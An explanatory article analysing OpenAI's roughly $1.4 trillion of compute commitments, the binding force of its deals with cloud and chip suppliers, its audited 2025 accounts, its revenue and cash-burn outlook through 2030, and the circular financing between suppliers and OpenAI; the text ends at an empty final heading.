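# Can OpenAI Pay for $1.4 Trillion of Computing Power?

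## What the $1.4 trillion consisted of

On 6 November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the company's commitments for computing infrastructure at about $1.4 trillion over the next eight years (Bort, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI has $20B ARR and about $1.4 trillion*). That averages $175 billion a year, more than thirteen times OpenAI's 2025 revenue of about $13 billion.

Altman did not accept the comparison. When the investor and podcast host Brad Gerstner raised the $13 billion, Altman answered that OpenAI was doing "well more revenue than that", as Slashdot reported, and in the post of 6 November he forecast more than $20 billion of annualised revenue by the end of the year. Annualised revenue, or run rate, is revenue from a recent period, often a single month, scaled up to a full year. For a fast-growing company it is well above the revenue earned over the year, so the $13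 billion and $20 billion figures can both be right. Journalists sometimes confused the two measures. Fortune (2025), for example, gave $20 billion as the revenue OpenAI expected for the whole of 2025. Even with $20 billion of revenue, the average annual bill would be almost nine times as large.

The money was for compute, the processing power OpenAI needs to train its models and to run them every time someone sends a request. Compute comes from specialised chips, housed in data centres by the hundred thousand. The industry measures data centres by the electric power they can draw, and one gigawatt is about the output of a nuclear reactor. The Information reported that OpenAI expected to end 2025 with roughly 2.4 gigawatts of Nvidia chips, up from 0.23 at the start of 2024. Altman's $1.4 trillion was for about 30 gigawatts.

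OpenAI executives estimated in 2025 that a gigawatt of computing capacity cost about $50 billion, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was still using that number in October 2026, as Cape Fear Advisors (2026) noted in *Adding It Up*. Seetharaman (2025), in *Altman touts trillion-dollar AI vision as OpenAI restructures to chase scale*, put the capital cost at more than $40 billion. Altman's own figures work out at $47 billion per gigawatt. In a post that PYMNTS covered in *OpenAI Aims to Add 1 Gigawatt of Compute Per Week*, he called the $1.4 trillion a "total cost of ownership", a term that normally covers both the purchase and running costs such as electricity. If building alone costs $40 to $50 billion, $47 billion leaves little room for running costs, so Altman seems to have used the term loosely. He also said the equipment would have a five-year life, according to Briefly's *5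 interesting quotes from Sam Altman's livestream*. Chips that start work in 2026 would then need replacing in 2031, within the eight years, and it is unclear whether the total allows for that.

OpenAI mostly rents this equipment. Its capital spending in the first quarter of 2026 was only $46 million, and it had no debt at the end of March, according to accounts that The Information reviewed and Dina (2026) summarised in *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look*. Usually, a cloud company or a property developer borrows money, builds the data centre, and charges OpenAI to use it. With $13 billion of revenue, OpenAI could not pay $50 billion up front for a single gigawatt, but it can rent and pay as capacity opens.

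Computing capacity is cheaper to rent on a long contract. In the filed contracts that Cape Fear Advisors examined, five-year deals cost roughly $10 billion to $19 billion per gigawatt per year, compared with about $40 billion for contracts of three to six months. OpenAI's largest deal, with the software and cloud company Oracle, comes to about $13 billion per gigawatt per year if all the capacity arrives. Over five years that is $67 billion per gigawatt, well above the cost of building that capacity. A total of rents will therefore differ from a total of construction costs, even for the same buildings.

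### The deals and how far they bind

Altman's total included both purchase commitments and letters of intent, which differ in how firm they are. A purchase commitment is a contractual promise to buy in the future. It can bind the buyer even though it does not appear as debt on the buyer's balance sheet. A letter of intent states what two parties plan to agree, and usually binds neither.

The table lists the main deals. Its information on signed contracts and cancellation terms comes from AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026), a newsletter's ledger of AI compute contracts that draws on suppliers' filings and company announcements.

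| Partner | Date | Size | What OpenAI promised | How binding, and later changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | July 2025 | Over $300 billion; up to 4.5 gigawatts | To rent data-centre capacity over five years | Signed; cancellation terms undisclosed; size unchanged in November 2026 |
| Microsoft | October 2025 | $250 billion | To buy that much additional service from Azure, Microsoft's cloud | Signed; cancellation terms undisclosed; size unchanged in November 2026 |
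| Amazon | November 2025 | $38 billion | To run its systems in Amazon's data centres | Signed; cancellation terms undisclosed; $100 billion larger since February 2026 |
| CoreWeave, a cloud company specialising in AI | By October 2025 | Over $22 billion | To rent computing capacity | Signed; OpenAI can cancel part |
| Cerebras, a chip start-up | Reported April 2026 | Over $20 billion | To pay for the use of Cerebras servers over three years | Signed; OpenAI can cancel part |
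| Nvidia | September 2025 | At least 10 gigawatts | To deploy Nvidia systems | Letter of intent; about 5 gigawatts since February 2026 |
| AMD, a rival chip maker | October 2025 | At least 6 gigawatts | To deploy AMD chips over several years | Not in the ledger's total; exit terms unclear |
| Broadcom, a chip and networking company | October 2025 | 10 gigawatts | To deploy chips of OpenAI's own design by 2029 | Not in the ledger's total; exit terms unclear |

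The Oracle contract is the biggest single piece. OpenAI (2025) described it as an agreement to develop "up to" 4.5 gigawatts, worth more than $300 billion over five years. Payments were to start only in 2027, when the contract begins, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI bets $300 billion on Oracle contract to power artificial intelligence expansion*. Oracle treated the promise as firm enough to report, and added $317 billion of future contract revenue in the quarter to August 2025, partly because of this deal. A year later it had $664 billion of such revenue on its books from all customers, as Cape Fear Advisors found in another *Adding It Up* article (2026), so OpenAI alone would account for a little under half. In November 2026 Oracle raised $20 billion and declared the contract fully funded, as Dina (2026) reported in *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*.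 That bears on whether Oracle can build the data centres, but doesn't show whether OpenAI can pay the rent.

OpenAI's commitment to Microsoft is the most plainly worded. OpenAI (2025) stated that it "has contracted to purchase" an additional $250 billion of Azure services, as part of a signed definitive agreement. The two companies amended their partnership in April 2026. The terms that Microsoft (2026) published don't mention the $250 billion, and they allow OpenAI to serve its products from any cloud. The published terms are only a summary, so the omission is weak evidence that the commitment was cancelled, and AIStockWire still listed the full amount in November.

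OpenAI's contract with Amazon was initially worth $38 billion, for access to hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips in Amazon's data centres, according to *OpenAI signs $38 billion deal to power AI tools* (2025), an Associated Press story published by Fortune. RTÉ reported that all the planned capacity was due to come online by the end of 2026, with room to expand afterwards. But the companies agreed to add $100 billion as early as February 2026, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Secures $110 Billion From Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank*.

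The two smaller contracts add less to the total. CoreWeave had disclosed over $22 billion by October 2025. The Cerebras agreement became public only after Altman gave the $1.4 trillion figure, and its cost could reach $30 billion, according to a Chinese news item carried in Sina's *全球算力告急！OpenAI豪掷1450亿疯狂囤算力* (2026).

The agreements with chip makers were much less firm, and Nvidia's was the least firm. In September 2025, Nvidia announced that OpenAI would deploy at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, and that Nvidia "intends" to invest in OpenAI as each gigawatt was deployed. Fortune (2025) reported in early December that the two companies had still not signed a final contract, and they never completed the deal in its original form. Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026) reports that a smaller share purchase replaced the planned investment and came with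 about 3 gigawatts of capacity for running models and 2 for training them, half of the original 10.

Nvidia had more to lose from this looseness than OpenAI did. According to Fortune's summary of its filings, Nvidia warns that it must order components more than a year ahead, often under contracts it cannot cancel, and could be left with surplus stock if customers scale back.

The AMD and Broadcom announcements give capacity and a timetable. AMD's deal covers at least 6 gigawatts of its graphics processors over several years. Under the Broadcom deal, OpenAI designs the chips, Broadcom supplies the networking, and the companies planned to start installation in late 2026 and finish by 2029, according to TrendForce (2025).

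### Why the totals disagree

The headline totals of 2025 appear to come from multiplying the number of gigawatts by roughly $50 billion. In late September the total was 17 gigawatts, with 10 from Nvidia and nearly 7 from Stargate, the data-centre programme that OpenAI had started with Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank. Newsio (2025) put that at $850 billion. In early October, after the AMD deal, the Financial Times counted more than 20 gigawatts and close to $1 trillion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has now signed $1 trillion worth of AI infrastructure contracts*. Nvidia's 10 gigawatts, AMD's 6 and Oracle's 4.5 add up to 20.5.

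Broadcom's 10 gigawatts bring the sum to 30.5, very close to the 30 gigawatts that Altman announced on 28 October. Altman may not have added them up this way, but an Axios report reposted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Wants To Get To $1 Trillion a Year in Infrastructure Spend* (2025) confirms that the $1.4 trillion included the deals with all four companies, among others. The bank HSBC later counted 36 gigawatts worth up to $1.8 trillion, which is again $50 billion per gigawatt. Altman also wanted to add a gigawatt every week, but he said "We're not committed to this yet," and none of these totals included it.

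Adding up the deals may count some of the same gigawatts twice. Nvidia's chips have to be installed in a data centre, and OpenAI rents its data centres from Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon and others. When OpenAI announced the Oracle sites, it said Oracle was already installing Nvidia racks at the first of them, in Abilene, Texas. If OpenAI promises Nvidia to deploy one gigawatt of chips, promises Oracle to rent one gigawatt of data centre capacity, and puts those chips in that data centre, it will have one gigawatt to pay for, though the press releases add up to two.

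It is hard to tell from outside how much overlap the $1.4 trillion contained. MEXC's *OpenAI signs over $1T in compute deals to power ChatGPT* noted at the time that it was unclear how Stargate fitted in with the Nvidia and AMD deals. If Oracle's 4.5 gigawatts ran entirely on chips from the other three, the total would fall from 30.5 gigawatts to 26, and the cost to about $1.2 trillion at Altman's price. The Microsoft and Amazon contracts were announced with a price but no gigawatts, so a total based on gigawatts might leave them out, or might already cover them through the chips they use. Altman gave the $1.4 trillion figure both before and after the Amazon deal of 3 November, which fits the idea that it already included that deal's chips, although $38 billion could also be too small to change the rounded figure.

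A stricter count includes only the contracts that had a price. In early November 2025 those were with Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon and CoreWeave, and they came to about $610 billion. Comparing this with the $1.4 trillion is rough because it sets rents against construction costs, but it suggests that priced contracts covered less than half of the total. Most of the rest was chip capacity, including capacity under a letter of intent that OpenAI and Nvidia later replaced with something half the size.

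### The counts of 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI told investors that it was aiming for about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, recalls that OpenAI presented this as a moderation. The cut is smaller than it looks because Altman's $1.4 trillion covered eight years, to late 2033. At an even $175 billion a year, the five years from 2026 to 2030 would have cost $875 billion, so the reduction over the same period is about a third.

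Even that third may be too high, because nobody expected spending to be the same every year. Oracle's contract starts in 2027, and Broadcom's chips were to arrive gradually until 2029. If OpenAI spent $600 billion by the end of 2030, it could still reach $1.4 trillion by spending about $267 billion a year over the next three years, a steep increase but one consistent with both figures. The figures also differ in scope. Altman was describing the full cost of 30 gigawatts, whoever paid to build them, while the February target covered what OpenAI itself would spend on compute.

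OpenAI's signed obligations went up that month, even though it lowered its public target and dropped part of a non-binding plan with Nvidia. That plan shrank by about 5 gigawatts, which is some $235 billion of capacity at Altman's price. On 27 February, a week after the lower target became public, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced the new partnership with Amazon, which added another $100 billion of commitments.

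The lower target did not last long. In July, *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026) reported a new projection of $750 billion by 2030. A presentation that OpenAI prepared that month for a computing deal, obtained by the Financial Times, gave a figure of $856 billion for 2026 to 2030. Stan cautions that the presentation's heading was computing power *and infrastructure*, so part of the increase may reflect a different definition, and the same difference might explain the gap between the two July numbers. Taken at face value, $856 billion is almost exactly the pace that Altman's original figure implied. On this evidence, OpenAI did reduce the spending it projected to investors in February, then reversed most or all of that reduction within five months.

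Signed contracts are harder to change than plans. On 31 March 2026 OpenAI had about $665 billion of purchase commitments off its balance sheet, most of it for compute, according to accounts that The Information reviewed. A month later it announced that it had signed contracts for 10 gigawatts of capacity in the United States. The original deadline for reaching that goal was 2029, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026), though OpenAI had said in September 2025 that it was on course to reach it by the end of 2025. Ten gigawatts is a third of what Altman had described as committed six months earlier.

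AIStockWire's ledger gives the most recent count of contracts, $730.4 billion in mid-November 2026. It includes each contract at its full stated value, even where that amount is only an upper limit. The total equals the sum of Oracle's $300 billion, Microsoft's $250 billion, Amazon's $138 billion, and $42.4 billion for CoreWeave and Cerebras together, which leaves nothing for Nvidia, AMD or Broadcom. The ledger therefore covers cloud contracts and largely avoids counting chips twice. Its total is close enough to the $665 billion in OpenAI's accounts that the two figures probably cover many of the same agreements.

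For most of the money, it is not publicly known whether OpenAI could cancel its commitments. OpenAI can cancel part of the CoreWeave and Cerebras contracts, but none of the documents behind the ledger give the cancellation terms for the other $688 billion. OpenAI's rival Anthropic had to publish its terms before selling shares to the public. AIStockWire marks $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancellable, although Anthropic can leave if a supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. OpenAI has made no such filing, so outsiders have to rely on what its suppliers disclose.

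The figures in those disclosures can also be tentative. In August 2026, OpenAI agreed to take up to about 8 gigawatts from a complex in Pike County, Ohio, with the first 0.8 gigawatts expected by 2028, according to *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Deccan Chronicle. The following month, SB Energy, the SoftBank company building for OpenAI in Ohio and Texas, reported a backlog of about $439 billion. It expected to book only about $1 billion of that as revenue within two years. Cape Fear Advisors found that the company's registration statement describes the backlog as "a hypothetical estimate based on management's assumptions".

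## Whether income and fundraising can cover the bills

OpenAI can pay for compute with what its business earns before compute costs, with the cash it already holds, and with new equity or debt. If these don't cover a payment when it falls due, the shortfall is the funding gap. The Oracle contract begins only in 2027, so the company has had some time to grow before the biggest bills arrive. The disagreement is over how fast it can grow and how long investors will fund the gap.

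### Altman's case for growth

Altman said in 2025 that revenue would rise steeply. On Gerstner's podcast of 31 October, he called the spending a "forward bet", as Ma reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s revenue is ‘well more’ than reports* (2025). He expected ChatGPT to keep growing and OpenAI to become an important cloud provider, with more income from a consumer device and from AI that automates science. He admitted that OpenAI could stumble, but he also saw a risk in buying too little compute, because a shortage would limit revenue. When Gerstner suggested that revenue might pass $100 billion in 2028 or 2029, Altman suggested 2027.

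In his post of 6 November, Altman forecast hundreds of billions of dollars of annualised revenue by 2030. He expected the new income to come from products for businesses, consumer devices, robotics and the sale of computing capacity to other companies. He added that OpenAI might raise more equity or debt.

OpenAI's audited revenue for 2025 was $13.07 billion, according to financial documents that Zitron (2026) described in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. Gerstner's $13 billion was therefore right for the year, and Altman's "well more revenue than that" can only have been true of the annualised rate when he spoke. Later reports that quarterly revenue almost tripled to $10 billion in a year suggest it was roughly $3.5 billion in the third quarter of 2025, or about $14 billion annualised. In the first quarter of 2026 it was $5.7 billion, or about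 $23 billion annualised, which makes Altman's forecast of more than $20 billion by the end of 2025 look sound.

OpenAI also had a record of beating its plans. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on the podcast that OpenAI had exceeded every business plan he had seen. Its 2025 revenue was well above an internal target of $10 billion, according to Stan's *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (2026).

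### HSBC's model

In November 2025 HSBC's analysts modelled OpenAI's income and costs to 2030. They expected OpenAI to have about 3 billion users by then, equal to 44% of adults outside China, and 10% of those users to pay, according to Techzine. At the time 5% of its roughly 800 million users paid, so HSBC was assuming that the number of paying users would rise from about 40 million to about 300 million. It also expected AI companies to win a share of the digital advertising market. On these assumptions OpenAI's revenue would be just over $213 billion in 2030, as Lichtenberg reported in *OpenAI won’t make money by 2030* (2025).

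HSBC put OpenAI's cloud and infrastructure costs at $792 billion from late 2025 to 2030, and found a funding gap of $207 billion. The figures in the press don't reproduce that gap. Techzine lists $282 billion of free cash flow, $26 billion from Nvidia's commitments and the sale of AMD shares, $24 billion of unused debt and equity facilities, and $17.5 billion of cash. Subtracting these from $792 billion leaves about $443 billion, more than twice the gap HSBC reported. Either the list omits a large source of money, or the items overlap with the costs in a way Techzine does not explain.

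Press reports also differ on the data-centre rent. Lichtenberg gives a figure of $620 billion without stating a period, while Techzine calls it an annual cost. OpenAI could not owe that much every year before 2030, since two years of it would exceed the $792 billion. It might owe that much annually once all 36 gigawatts in HSBC's count were running. The rent would then be about $17 billion per gigawatt per year, within the range of the five-year contracts that Cape Fear Advisors examined. HSBC expected only a third of the capacity to be available by the end of the decade, so on this reading the largest bills would come after the period it modelled.

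The result depends heavily on the share of users who pay. If 20% of users subscribed instead of 10%, HSBC estimated that OpenAI would earn another $194 billion, almost enough to close the gap. This is probably a total over several years, because earning it in 2030 alone would require each of the 300 million extra subscribers to pay about $650, and the standard ChatGPT Plus subscription costs $240 a year. HSBC expected much less from adding users, about $36 billion for every additional 500 million.

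A year later, subscriptions were rising fast enough to support HSBC's assumption. OpenAI announced on 2 December 2026 that ChatGPT had passed 100 million paying users, according to the Chinese analysis *OpenAI被困在增长里* (虎嗅网, 2026). That is about two and a half times the number a year earlier, and a third of what HSBC assumed for 2030.

### The audited accounts for 2025

Zitron's documents allow a comparison of two full years.

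| Billions of dollars | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.7 | 13.07 |
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.5 |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 |
| Operating loss | 8.78 | 20.92 |

OpenAI's net loss for 2025 was $60.35 billion, much larger than its operating loss. Most of the difference was a $41.55 billion charge for changes in the value of convertible interests and warrants, which are rights that investors can turn into shares. Accountants treat some of these rights as a liability. When the company becomes more valuable, the liability grows and the company records a loss, even though it pays out no cash. OpenAI then assigned $21.8 billion of the net loss to other holders of interests in the business, which left the $38.5 billion that Zitron reported as its loss. The operating loss is more useful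 for judging whether OpenAI can pay its suppliers.

OpenAI had $5.57 billion left after paying its cost of revenue, which is what it spent to deliver the products it sold. This gave it a gross margin of about 43%. It spent more than three times that $5.57 billion on research and development.

Optimists can point to OpenAI's margin, which has risen from only about 28% in 2024. If each sale brings in more than it costs to deliver, enough sales will eventually pay for the research. At a 43% margin, OpenAI would have needed about $62 billion of revenue to cover its 2025 spending on research, marketing and administration. Its annualised revenue reached $50 billion only nine months after the year ended.

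Critics answer that this spending keeps rising. OpenAI's revenue and operating loss for the third quarter of 2026 imply costs of about $23.5 billion, more than two-thirds of what it spent in all of 2025. Zitron doubts that the company can ever become profitable. The margin would settle the argument only if OpenAI could slow its research without losing customers, and the accounts contain no evidence on whether it could.

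OpenAI's expenses with Microsoft, then its main cloud supplier, were $17.2 billion in 2025, about half of all its costs. Without them, OpenAI would still have made an operating loss of $3.7 billion, which is a rough measure of its result before compute. It burned about $8 billion in cash over the year, less than its full operating loss, according to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. Operating losses include costs that use no cash, such as pay in shares, and OpenAI still owed Microsoft $3.64 billion at the end of the year.

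### How fast revenue has to grow

OpenAI has raised its revenue forecast for 2030 as its spending plans have changed. It gave investors a figure of about $280 billion in February 2026 and $350 billion in the July presentation that Stan described. To meet the February forecast, revenue would have to grow from $13.07 billion by an average of about 85% a year for five years, since (280 ÷ 13.07)^(1/5) − 1 ≈ 0.85.

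| Forecast | Starting revenue | Revenue in 2030 | Growth needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSBC, November 2025 | $13.07 billion in 2025 | $213 billion | 75% |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | $13.07 billion in 2025 | $280 billion | 85% |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | $36 billion in 2026 | $350 billion | 77% |

HSBC's forecast was only slightly less ambitious than OpenAI's own, and it still left a gap of $207 billion.

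OpenAI has grown faster than this so far. Revenue rose by about 250% in 2025, and will rise by nearly 170% in 2026 if it reaches the $35 billion that the company now expects. But the plan depends heavily on above-average growth in 2027, when OpenAI forecasts revenue of about $105 billion, three times as much as in 2026, as Dina reported in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026). If OpenAI meets that forecast, it would then need to grow by just under 50% a year to reach $350 billion in 2030.

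Even under this plan, OpenAI would need a lot of investors' money. The July presentation showed spending exceeding cash from the business by $278 billion from 2026 to 2030 (negative free cash flow), down from the $305 billion OpenAI projected in May. The other $578 billion of the $856 billion planned for compute and infrastructure would have to come from customers or from the partners that finance much of the construction.

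### The 2026 results

OpenAI's revenue grew unevenly in 2026. It rose 18% in the second quarter, from $5.7 billion to $6.7 billion, which Wheatley (2026) called disappointing in *OpenAI falls further behind Anthropic, with disappointing revenue growth and mounting losses*. In the third quarter it rose nearly 50% to $10 billion, helped by new models, price cuts and a greater focus on AI agents (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026).

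OpenAI's losses grew more slowly than its sales. Its adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). It lost $1.09 for every dollar of revenue, down from about $1.50 in the second quarter. The adjusted figure excludes stock-based pay, which cost $2.6 billion in the third quarter, according to *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (金融界, 2026). Including it, the loss was $13.5 billion, or $1.35 per dollar of revenue, compared with $1.60 in 2025.

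Growth then stalled. OpenAI ended November with about $50 billion of annualised revenue, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). That was about 20% below the company's internal expectations, which implies OpenAI had expected around $62 billion. It had hoped to reach at least $70 billion by the end of December.

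Investors already had reason to be wary of the measure, because in October OpenAI reported annualised revenue about $20 billion lower than it had indicated a month before (Landymore, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, 2026). Landymore explained in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026) that OpenAI combines income from active subscriptions with a yearly projection of how much customers will use its products. The figure can therefore change with the projection even if sales do not. OpenAI declined to tell Fortune how it calculates the figure.

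People familiar with the company partly blamed the flat revenue on the poor reception of its newest model, GPT-6.2. That can explain only the last two weeks, because OpenAI released the model on 17 November and revenue had been flat since the end of September. Competition is a better explanation for October. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 only 19 days after OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and Google launched Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October at a fifth of Astra's price, according to 虎嗅网. If customers switch this quickly, OpenAI cannot safely cut its research spending to improve its accounts.

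OpenAI disputes this pessimistic view. It told Fortune that advertising was "scaling rapidly", that cybersecurity products were another major focus, and that its annualised revenue from businesses had doubled in the third quarter, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (2026). Business customers now provide more than half of its revenue, as Altman's 2025 forecast partly predicted. But the doubling came before growth stalled, so it isn't evidence that growth has resumed.

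Annualised advertising sales rose from $1 billion in August to $3 billion in early December. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, based the December figure on a single day's sales, on Cyber Monday, one of the busiest online shopping days of the year. Even at $3 billion, advertising is about 6% of the total. The consumer device that Altman counted on was still in development.

The stall barely affects the forecast for 2026, since three months at an annual rate of $50 billion bring in $12.5 billion and OpenAI expected nearly $13 billion. It matters far more for 2027. To earn $105 billion that year, OpenAI would have to increase its annualised revenue from $50 billion to around $175 billion by the end of the year, or by about 11% a month. Its revenue grew by about 14% a month in the third quarter of 2026, but by less than 6% a month in the second.

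### How long the cash will last

OpenAI has also spent more than it planned. In February it expected to burn $25 billion in cash in 2026. It now expects to burn $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). Its forecast for 2026 revenue rose by only about $5 billion in the same period. Much of the spending is on compute contracts, OpenAI's own chip and its consumer device.

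OpenAI can pay its bills for now. It held roughly $25 billion of cash at the end of 2025, then raised $122 billion early in 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, the largest private funding round on record. Some of the investors were also its suppliers. OpenAI says it had more than $130 billion of cash at the end of September (박, *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아*, 2026). The Information reported over $100 billion, which is consistent with that figure but much less exact.

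If OpenAI used $20 billion of the $130 billion in the last quarter of 2026, it would begin 2027 with about $110 billion. If it burned $40 billion that year as planned, $70 billion would remain. The July forecast leaves about $193 billion of cash burn for 2028 to 2030, so OpenAI would still need to raise more than $120 billion. It would need about $20 billion more if the overspending in 2026 adds to the five-year total.

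In a worse case, annualised revenue stays at $50 billion throughout 2027, leaving OpenAI $55 billion short of its forecast. The effect on cash depends on its contracts. If delivery costs fell in line with sales, at the 2025 gross margin, OpenAI would burn about $24 billion more than forecast. If it had to pay for the computing capacity anyway, it would burn the full $55 billion more. Total burn for the year would therefore be between $64 billion and $95 billion. OpenAI could still get through 2027 without new money, but it would enter 2028 with less than a year's cash and with the Oracle contract under way.

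### Raising the rest

OpenAI is finding it harder to raise money. In September 2026 it set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation above $1.4 trillion. Demand was weak, and it cut the target to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. It had raised about $11 billion by early November and has since given investors more time. Investors complained about how fast it was burning cash and how little they could see of its finances, according to a Financial Times report that Landymore summarised in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (2026).

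The missing $9 billion is small compared with the cash OpenAI already holds. Investors' reluctance is more worrying because OpenAI will need far larger sums after 2027. Price is part of the problem. Even the reduced valuation is almost 50% higher than the one investors paid earlier in the year, and it is 25 times OpenAI's annualised revenue. Anthropic listed at about $1.5 trillion in November, less than 19 times its annualised revenue in October, though the comparison is approximate because the two companies count some sales differently. An investor in both told the Financial Times that they "do not deserve to be within 20 per cent of one another".

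OpenAI also plans to borrow, but it has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes debt expensive. A stock market listing is therefore the most obvious way to raise a large amount. In August, many observers expected one before the end of 2026. OpenAI has since postponed it to 2027, and Huxiu (虎嗅网) reports that the target is the first half of that year. Two investors told the Financial Times that OpenAI might have to list at a valuation below $1.25 trillion unless the mood about AI improves soon.

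Anthropic raised $81 billion in its initial public offering, the most any company has ever raised in one. If OpenAI raised the same amount, it would still be about $40 billion short of what its July plan requires by 2030.

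## Suppliers that finance their customer, and the bubble argument

Most of the money OpenAI raised in early 2026 came from companies that sell it computing power. According to Tech Times, Amazon committed $50 billion and Nvidia $30 billion, together about two-thirds of the $122 billion total. SoftBank, which owns a company building data centres for OpenAI, committed another $30 billion. Critics call this circular financing, because a supplier invests in a customer or lends to it, and the customer uses the money to buy from the supplier. OpenAI gets help with its bills, but the supplier could lose both its investment and its future sales if OpenAI runs out of money.

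### How the Nvidia and AMD deals work

In September, Nvidia (2025) announced a letter of intent offering OpenAI up to $100 billion in stages. That is up to $10 billion for each of the planned 10 gigawatts, or about a fifth of the cost. Huang had told analysts a month earlier that about $35 billion of the cost of a gigawatt went to Nvidia, so the company would have received more than it put in. OpenAI and its data-centre partners would still have had to find the other $40 billion per gigawatt elsewhere.

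Nvidia soon warned its shareholders that it might never sign a final agreement. In December 2025 its finance chief, Colette Kress, confirmed that Nvidia's forecast of $500 billion in data-centre bookings excluded the OpenAI plan, as Tech Times reported. By March 2026 Huang considered the $100 billion "probably not in the cards", partly because OpenAI was preparing to list its shares. The $30 billion that Nvidia committed instead has no deployment milestones. Nvidia has less money at risk, but it gave up the original plan's option to stop investing if the data centres ran late.

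AMD offered OpenAI a warrant instead of cash. According to AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to American securities regulators, OpenAI can buy up to 160 million AMD shares for one cent each. OpenAI earns the rights to these shares in stages. It earns the first batch after AMD delivers one gigawatt of its MI450 chips, and the full number only if it or its partners buy six gigawatts. AMD's share price also has to reach a series of targets, rising to $600 for the final batch, and further technical and commercial conditions must be met before OpenAI can use the rights. Any rights it has not earned by 5 October 2030 lapse. AMD describes only the purchase of the first gigawatt as binding.

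AMD's shares traded at about $484 in early November 2026, according to International Business Times' *The Deal With Meta & OpenAI Just Cost AMD $1.1 Billion* (2026). At that price, the 160 million shares OpenAI could earn would be worth $77 billion, or almost $13 billion for each gigawatt. OpenAI could sell them to help pay for the chips, so the warrant works like a large discount. AMD's other shareholders would bear the cost, because they would own a smaller part of the company. OpenAI had earned none of the shares by 26 September, so the discount has not yet helped it pay its bills.

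### Where one dollar goes

Suppose Nvidia invests one dollar in OpenAI, OpenAI spends it on data-centre rent, and the data centre's operator spends it on Nvidia chips that cost, say, 30 cents to make. The companies would record these transactions as follows.

| Step | Nvidia | OpenAI | Data-centre operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia buys new OpenAI shares | Swaps $1 of cash for $1 of shares; no revenue | Gains $1 of cash; no revenue | No entry |
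| OpenAI pays rent | No entry | Records a $1 cost, which adds to its loss | Records $1 of revenue |
| The operator buys chips | Records $1 of revenue and 30 cents of cost | No entry | Swaps $1 of cash for $1 of chips, whose cost it spreads over several years |

Nvidia ends up with 70 cents of profit and a dollar's worth of OpenAI shares. In effect, it has swapped chips that cost 30 cents to make for those shares. Every accounting entry can be correct even though no money has yet come in from outside the arrangement.

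The outside money has to come from people and businesses that pay to use OpenAI's products. If they don't pay enough, OpenAI's shareholders lose first. Nvidia would write off its dollar of shares, which would cancel its 70 cents of profit and leave it worse off by the 30 cents the chips cost. The operator could lose much more, because in practice it usually borrows to buy the chips before the rent comes in, and it still has to repay its lenders if OpenAI stops paying. If it can't, the lenders lose too.

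### Inflated sales

Some critics say that these deals inflate suppliers' sales. In the worst case, a supplier would use its own money to create revenue from goods that nobody needs. There is good evidence against this, since OpenAI uses the chips and its customers paid it $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Oracle says that OpenAI trained Astra, its GPT-6 model, at the Abilene campus. The amounts are also small compared with Nvidia's total sales. Even if OpenAI spent all of Nvidia's $30 billion on Nvidia chips, that would be only 6% of the $500 billion in bookings that Nvidia was forecasting in late 2025.

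AMD's incentives are larger relative to its sales, so the criticism applies more strongly to AMD. Colliander (2026) reports in *AMD:s AI-avtal kostar över en miljard dollar* that Bob O'Donnell of the research firm Technalysis thinks the incentives played a role in some of the sales, but that pent-up demand for an alternative to Nvidia mattered more.

The deals can still make a supplier's business look more profitable than it is. In the third quarter of 2026, AMD recorded a $1.1 billion charge for the warrants it gave OpenAI and Meta, which has a similar deal. AMD revalues the warrants every quarter, so their cost rises with its share price, and it expects the revaluations to grow. Its adjusted earnings, which leave out the charge and some other items, were $2.09 per share, compared with $1.46 under standard accounting rules.

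Deutscher (2026) reports in *Nvidia, OpenAI earnings revelations send tech stocks lower* that the US Securities and Exchange Commission is looking into possible accounting issues at Nvidia. Nvidia's late quarterly filing disclosed material weaknesses in its internal controls, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Nvidia's 10-Q Delay, Material Weaknesses, and What It Means* (2026). Neither source links these problems to OpenAI, so they are weak evidence about circular financing.

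### Dependence on one customer

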